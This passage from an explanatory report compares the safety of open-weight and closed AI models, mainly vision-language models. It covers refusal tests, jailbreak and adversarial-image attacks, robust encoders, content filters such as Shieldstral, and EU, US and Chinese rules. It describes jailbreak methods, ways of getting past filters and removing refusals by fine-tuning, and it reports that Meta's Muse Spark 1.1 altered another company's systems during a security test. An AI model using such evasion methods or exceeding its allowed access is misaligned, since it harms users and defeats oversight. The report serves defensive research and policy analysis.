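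The non-profit SaferAI compared Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 with the closed Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. GLM-5.2 accepts only text, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes, so the result is not direct evidence about open VLMs.

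The result is still worrying because GLM-5.2 is so capable. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, rated its cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. But a model that refuses no cyber tasks is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack on its own systems after closed models had refused to help.

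Other open-weight models besides GLM-5.2 also have weak refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) also found DeepSeek's safeguards brittle. Open models have, however, made closed ones easier to test. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard, and open-weight models to rate some of them, because closed models often refused to do this work.

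### Why the scores do not isolate openness

A safety score for a closed service normally covers the model together with any safeguards its developer has added. Suppose a closed model gives harmful answers to 20% of test requests and a filter stops 80% of those answers, so customers receive harmful answers to 4% of requests. An open-weight model that answers 10% of the same requests harmfully, tested without a filter, would look much worse even though the model itself is safer. The 4% figure is the right one for someone choosing a service, but it doesn't show what would change if the closed model's weights were published.

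Instructions also affect how models behave in safety tests. Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 and the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B either to avoid harm or to be helpful, and counted how many requests each model refused.

| Model and instruction | Borderline requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, avoid harm | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, be helpful | 10.4% | 53.9% |
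| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, avoid harm | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, be helpful | 30.7% | 57.5% |

The closed model refused more unsafe requests under the cautious instruction, and the open model refused slightly more under the other instruction. Either model could therefore appear safer in a test, depending on the instruction. Companies add hidden instructions to many consumer products, while people who run an open model write the instructions themselves.

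The models also differ in size, ability and the effort their developers put into safety. Ability seems to matter less than effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that a model's general ability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and he attributes the improvements to engineering investment. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5, both closed, fits that explanation. If the companies that spend most on safety also keep their weights closed, a comparison of open and closed models partly measures spending on safety.

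Fixed tests can also miss attacks made for a particular model. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to the target's answers, because running them on every request would have cost too much. The choice of attacks made a large difference in their results. Only 1.8% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 46% of those assembled by an expert, even though the expert had not tailored them to Gemini.

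A test that records no successful jailbreaks may still have missed some. If 3 in every 1,000 variants worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working variants about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate more than 300,000 would work. The automatic judge also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked by hand, though it rarely counted a failed attempt as a success.

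### A comparison that would isolate it

A fairer experiment would use the same weights throughout and change one condition at a time. Researchers could run an open-weight VLM with and without a filter, and give one team of attackers the weights and another team only black-box access.

| | Attackers can only send requests | Attackers also have the VLM's weights |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Tests the model's own refusals | Shows what the weights add to an attack on the bare model |
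| Filter on | Resembles a closed service | Resembles a hosting company's service built on an open-weight model |

If *h* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, then

effect of the filter = *h*(no filter, black-box) − *h*(filter, black-box),

effect of releasing the weights = *h*(filter, white-box) − *h*(filter, black-box).

Both teams would need the same time, computing power and number of attempts on the final target. The researchers would also have to send harmless and borderline requests, since a filter that blocks everything would otherwise score best. They could repeat the experiment with images altered to cause false descriptions, which may give different results from jailbreaks.

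This design covers only attacks on a service that someone else runs. Attackers with their own copy of the model can leave out the filter and fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so a separate test should measure how much work that takes. The developer of a closed model could make the whole experiment possible by giving the weights to a trusted outside team. But no experiment on a single model can show whether companies train models differently when they plan to release the weights.

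### Encoders trained to resist altered images

Some defences change the model itself. *Robust CLIP*, by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen (2024), introduced a way to make CLIP's vision encoder less sensitive to small alterations without retraining the rest of a VLM. The method is a form of adversarial fine-tuning, which means further training on adversarial images. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, training looks for the φ that

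minimises the sum over all training pictures *x* of max ‖φ(*x′*) − φ₀(*x*)‖²,

where the maximum covers every altered picture *x′* within the perturbation budget. For each picture, the program first searches for the alteration that moves the new encoder's features furthest from the original ones. It then adjusts the new encoder to bring those features back. A slightly altered photo of a bicycle should end up with nearly the same features as the clean photo had in the original CLIP.

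The method needs no captions or labels. Because the new features stay close to the old ones, users can put the new encoder into an existing VLM and keep its connector and language model. However, the search slows training. If it takes ten gradient calculations per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

The team tested the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 against attackers who had all the weights. The version trained with a budget of 4/255 answered about 30% of questions about photographs correctly under attack at that budget, while the original model got almost none right. On unaltered photographs, accuracy fell from about 75% to 68%. It fell more, from about 37% to 28%, on questions that required reading text in the picture. Reading small letters depends on fine differences between pixels, and training made the encoder less sensitive to them.

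In 2025, two teams introduced adversarial images much earlier in training. *Robust-LLaVA*, by Hashmat Malik and colleagues, connected a language model to large encoders trained on adversarial images from the start. It was about twice as robust as earlier methods at captioning images and one and a half times as robust at answering questions about them. *Double Visual Defense*, by Zeyu Wang and colleagues, trained a CLIP-style model on adversarial images from scratch, then used such images again when teaching the full VLM to follow instructions. Both approaches require far more training than repairing a finished encoder, so they suit developers building a new model.

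The transfer attacks on commercial models in the previous section mostly used a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the budget the Tübingen team trained its encoder to withstand. Robustness at 4/255 doesn't guarantee robustness at 16/255, and training for the larger budget would probably reduce ordinary accuracy further. A robust encoder mainly protects users from pictures that someone else has altered, and does nothing about users who type harmful requests.

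Developers of both open and closed models can use these encoders. Outsiders can check whether an open-weight model's encoder is robust and replace it if it isn't, but they can't tell whether OpenAI's models have become harder to mislead because of a better encoder or something else.

### Filters in front of the model

Filters do not reduce the main model's accuracy on the requests they let through. Timm and colleagues recommend screening requests and answers, as well as monitoring the model's reasoning and internal numbers, so that one safeguard can catch what another misses. A company that hosts an open-weight model can do all of this. Customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider to monitor its internals but can add their own filters.

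Mistral's Shieldstral, which the company released in August 2026, is a filter that anyone can download. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says it runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain that the operator asks a yes-or-no question in ordinary language about a text, a picture or both, such as whether the content promotes violence. The model calculates a number for each answer, *z*ᵧₑₛ and *z*ₙₒ, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

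*s* = exp(*z*ᵧₑₛ) / (exp(*z*ᵧₑₛ) + exp(*z*ₙₒ)).

A score above 0.5 normally counts as a violation. A children's website could lower that threshold, and a hospital could write a rule that allows pictures of wounds. To teach the filter such distinctions, Calvi and colleagues paired the same content with different questions. For a text about arson, for example, they asked one question whose answer was yes and another, about a related harm, whose answer was no.

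The filter Shieldstral had an average F1 score of 83.8 on three image collections, compared with 77.6 for the next best filter, OmniGuard. If it had as many misses as false alarms, it would miss about one in six unsafe images. Only 4.5 million of its 54.1 million training examples included images, because unsafe images are harder to collect than text and the team could not simply generate them.

Harm that arises only from combining a picture with its text may be a particular weakness. For some of the training data, Calvi and colleagues labelled a picture-text pair unsafe if either part was unsafe alone. Under that rule, the rooftop picture with the remark about falling would count as safe, and a history question about a violent photograph would count as unsafe. Palaskar and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in VLMs. Other training examples may partly correct for this, but the three image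 tests were not designed to check whether they do.

None of those tests used adversarial images either. GPT-5.5 missed most of the unsafe pictures in one of them, UnsafeBench, once the pictures had been slightly altered. Calvi and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model in Shieldstral, so its vision encoder is presumably unchanged from the public model they started with. An attacker could therefore use that public model to prepare adversarial images without downloading the filter.

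The filter in *SingGuard* (2026) checks a request, an answer or both against a list of rules and names any rule that was broken. According to the paper, the filter may label a risk as safe if no rule covers it, so its reliability depends on how well the operator writes the list. The system in *SHIELD* (2025) can block a request, redirect it to safe educational information, or pass it on with extra instructions. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest. One version uses the closed GPT-5-mini as its filter, so an operator can protect an open VLM with a closed model if users' pictures are allowed to go to an outside company.

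Using several filters may not be much safer than using one. If two filters each missed 16% of unsafe pictures and their errors were independent, only 2.6% would get past both. But if both use the same vision encoder, a picture that fools one will probably fool the other. A filter that shares an encoder with the VLM it protects has the same problem. Operators would therefore do better to combine filters with different encoders, or to check the VLM's answer as well as the picture.

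The Shieldstral filter can protect a school's homework assistant from its users and from altered pictures, but someone who runs the assistant's model at home can leave it out.

### Published and secret defences

Publishing a filter also lets attackers practise on it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that operators must run the filter on their own machines because Mistral doesn't offer it as an online service. An attacker can do the same and try millions of pictures without anyone noticing. Meta's tests of Llama Guard Vision showed that pictures prepared with a filter's own weights can get past it far more often. A provider that keeps its filter secret can notice attackers practising on it and change it without warning.

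Keeping a defence secret does not make it strong, though. Anthropic's filter had withstood over 3,700 hours of human attempts, with only one full success, but AISI found an automatic attack on it. The attack used only information about whether the filter had blocked each input. If outsiders have never tested a provider's filter, nobody outside the company knows whether it works or has flaws that no one has noticed.

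Developers can be wrong about their own defences too. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences against adversarial images. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to use. The researchers could break six of those completely and one partly because they had the details. If companies had put the same defences into closed products, the weaknesses would probably have lasted longer, and customers would have believed the original claims.

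The best approach is probably to publish the method and let outside testers attack it with full knowledge, while keeping the exact filter in use private and replacing it often. Kerckhoffs's principle fits this arrangement better than it fits a whole VLM, because a filter with three billion weights is small enough to retrain regularly, and customers don't have to rebuild their products when it changes. A secret filter can still leak, so the provider needs tests showing that it works reasonably well against someone who has a copy.

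Users of open filters can get only part of this protection. A company could fine-tune a private copy of Shieldstral, but attacks prepared on public Qwen2-VL models often worked on private copies too, and a fine-tuned filter may have the same weakness. A robust encoder depends much less on secrecy. The Tübingen team measured its accuracy against attackers who already had the weights, so publishing them does not lower the measured accuracy. But with this encoder, LLaVA still lost more than half of its correct answers under attack.

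## What the law requires of open and closed models

No law required developers to build the filters and robust encoders described in the previous section. A law could require precautions before release, while developers can still apply them to every copy of a model, and could require developers of closed models to give outside auditors access. By December 2026, the European Union had binding rules for both open and closed models. The United States had a voluntary review that apparently left out open weights, and China had proposed export controls with easier terms for open releases.

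### The EU's duties and its exemption for open models

All but the smallest VLMs are likely to count as general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or create images or video from text.

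Since August 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

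BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that open-source developers need not keep the documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must use a licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution" (Article 53(2), quoted in Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, 2024) and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or that require very large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences include the latter requirement.

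Article 53(2) doesn't mention training data or code, so an open-weight model with a free licence gets the same exemption as a fully open one. BDO gives transparency as one reason for the exemption, which makes sense for Molmo 2-O because anyone can read its data. For a typical open-weight VLM, however, the exemption removes a duty to record information that the release doesn't contain, such as how the developer obtained and selected its data, which nobody can work out from the weights alone.

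The public summary fills only part of this gap. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the websites that supplied most of the scraped material, but not the individual items. An auditor could learn which photo sites a closed VLM's developer had used, but couldn't count how often captions about crime accompany pictures of Black people, the way Girrbach and colleagues did for LAION-400M.

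In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would mainly postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and would leave the open-source exemption unchanged.

### When an open model loses the exemption

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models.

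A common rule of thumb shows which VLMs are likely to be affected:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Suppose *D* is 30 trillion, an invented but plausible figure. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B would then have taken about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, less than half the limit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi as "3T-class", meaning that it has about three trillion weights. Models of that size usually use only some of their weights for each token, but 56 billion, less than 2% of Kimi's total, would be enough to reach the limit. The exemption therefore probably covers most open VLMs but not the leading ones.

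Developers of open models can carry out only some of the extra duties. They can test a model before release as thoroughly as developers of closed models can. After release, they can report only the incidents that people tell them about, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, partly allows for this. Özcan and colleagues write that because misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, the Code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model.

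Removing dangerous training data is one safeguard that open developers can provide, since users can't switch it off as they can a filter. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot says it did something similar by cutting hacking data before it released the model's weights. Someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model to hack.

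Derivatives are harder to regulate. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning uses far less, so most makers of derivatives have no such duties. Yet even harmless fine-tuning can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, as Wang and colleagues found with Qwen2-VL.

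### Llama 3.2 in Europe

Regulation can also lead a developer to withhold an open model from a whole region. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 with two versions that accepted images, but did not license those two to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Europeans could still download the text-only versions.

Two months earlier, Meta had told Axios that it would hold back its multimodal models because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta was less concerned about the AI Act than about data protection law, particularly whether it could train models on Europeans' posts. Britain had almost the same data protection law, but Meta found British regulators more predictable and didn't exclude British users.

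The exclusion didn't apply to people who used a product built on the models. Someone in Lisbon could use an app that ran Llama 3.2 Vision, but a laboratory there had no licence to download the weights and examine them, so the open-weight VLM was in effect closed to European auditors. The Oxford team that took over agents by altering desktop backgrounds needed the access to weights that the licence denied to EU residents.

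The licence's exclusion has no end date, so it continues to apply unless Meta grants new rights. Meta repeated it in April 2025 for Llama 4, whose models all accept images. Other developers, such as Alibaba, did not exclude Europeans. Alibaba released Qwen2-VL at about the same time as Llama 3.2, so EU law didn't make it impossible to offer open VLMs in the EU.

### The American review and open-weight models

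An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that lets the US government examine leading models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that a review can last up to 30 days and focuses on advanced cyber abilities and other threats to national security. The order expressly does not create a compulsory licence. According to the legal publication Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new act of Congress to create one lawfully.

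In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that companies that don't cooperate face the threat of export controls or other intervention. HSF Kramer says the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check what the government tests or what counts as a failure.

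The safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to an industry campaign led by Nvidia. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models but wrong to win them an exemption from review. In August, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems after a testing company's mistake let it reach the internet during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously just because anyone will be able to download it.

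The usual objection is that users can strip an open-weight model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so testing the original reveals little about the versions criminals will use. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning, or get round them by training another model on its answers. The comparison is weak because a closed provider controls the fine-tuning it sells.

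A better answer to the objection is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. A review before release also matters more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall it afterwards.

A review achieves little unless the government can stop a model that fails it. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that banning Chinese models in the US would handicap American researchers while the rest of the world kept using the models. It adds that a ban would endanger safety talks with Beijing and deprive defenders of useful tools, such as the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems.

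MacCarthy would ban only models that fail their assessment. He points out that American law reaches Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, through which most people get and run such models. His argument is strongest for the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with three trillion weights takes up 1.5 terabytes and needs at least nineteen 80-gigabyte chips to hold it. A small VLM that runs on a single chip would be much harder to suppress.

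The argument for exempting open-weight models from the review itself is that it would mainly delay American developers, since Moonshot can publish a model without U.S. government approval. In December, the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by roughly three months, so a thirty-day delay would equal about a third of that gap. As long as the criteria are secret, officials could also hold up an open release without explaining why. To address the uneven delay, MacCarthy proposes making review a condition of access to the American market for all models, including foreign ones, and seeking China's cooperation.

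Secret criteria are a problem for closed models too, which is a reason to publish the criteria rather than to exempt open-weight models. The burden on American developers is a stronger objection, at least while Chinese models of similar ability are free to download.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls cover models, agents and computing clusters. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict a large model that meets any one of several conditions, including using at least 10^26 operations in training, having at least two trillion weights, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models.

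The controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. The commerce ministry explained how they apply in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻. A developer needs no export licence if a foreign customer uses a restricted model through a programming interface, a website or an app, because the model stays in China. The developer would need a licence to install the model on a customer's computers abroad.

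Publishing a restricted model's weights also counts as an export, but the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, granted almost as soon as developers report them. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. 荣 therefore expects no real restriction on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed the limit, with more than two trillion weights each. Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds it and gets no such exemption, though foreigners could still use it online.

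Until the final rules take effect, companies must register before exporting a listed technology and judge for themselves whether theirs is on the list. The system seems to work quickly for open releases. According to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad within six days of the announcement. Stan (2026) quotes the account in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, but neither company had confirmed the claim.

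An open developer can meet some of the proposed limits before release. Stan reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code automatically. But the conditions for large models concern their data, size and ability, not how well they refuse harmful requests. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues write that these rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

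Licence terms that are permissive today could become stricter. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. In July, according to AsiaOne, Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If they did so, copies already abroad would keep working, but their users would get no new versions or fixes from the developer.

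### Access for governments and access for researchers

The AI Act gives regulators more access to closed models than the American or Chinese rules do. The Commission can demand a developer's documentation and evaluate the model itself, through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code access. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Such an evaluation could come close to the white-box audits that Casper and colleagues want.

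However, the experts would be working for the Commission. A university researcher who suspects that a closed VLM misdescribes some groups of people has no right under the AI Act to examine it. The earlier Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act includes no similar right. The Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to give some outside evaluators free access to models with systemic risk, but companies can choose not to sign.

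The American framework gives the government access to models on terms that the public can't read. Through China's registration, companies tell the ministries which technologies they intend to export, but this doesn't open any model to independent study.

### One model under three sets of rules

Publishing a model's weights changes its developer's legal duties, as the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. The model accepts images, and Moonshot published its weights on Hugging Face in November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. The table compares the duties Moonshot would have if it offered the model only through its own service with those it would have after publishing the weights.

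| Rules | Own service only | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| EU, training above 10^25 operations | All ordinary duties, plus notification, safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same |
| EU, training below 10^25 operations | Documentation, information for companies building on the model, EU representative, copyright policy, data summary | Copyright policy and data summary, if the licence qualifies |
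| US framework | No legal duty, but possible pressure to offer early access | No legal duty; apparently outside the review |
| China, until final rules | No registration for online access | Registration before release |
| China, if the draft takes effect | No export licence for online access | Automatic licence for the release, then no control on public copies |

The first row probably applies to Kimi, so publishing the weights would not reduce Moonshot's obligations in the EU, and in China it adds a step. A smaller VLM would benefit more from the European exemption and would probably fall below the Chinese limits.

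None of these duties entitles an independent researcher to examine Kimi. Researchers with enough hardware can do so anyway, because Moonshot published the weights.
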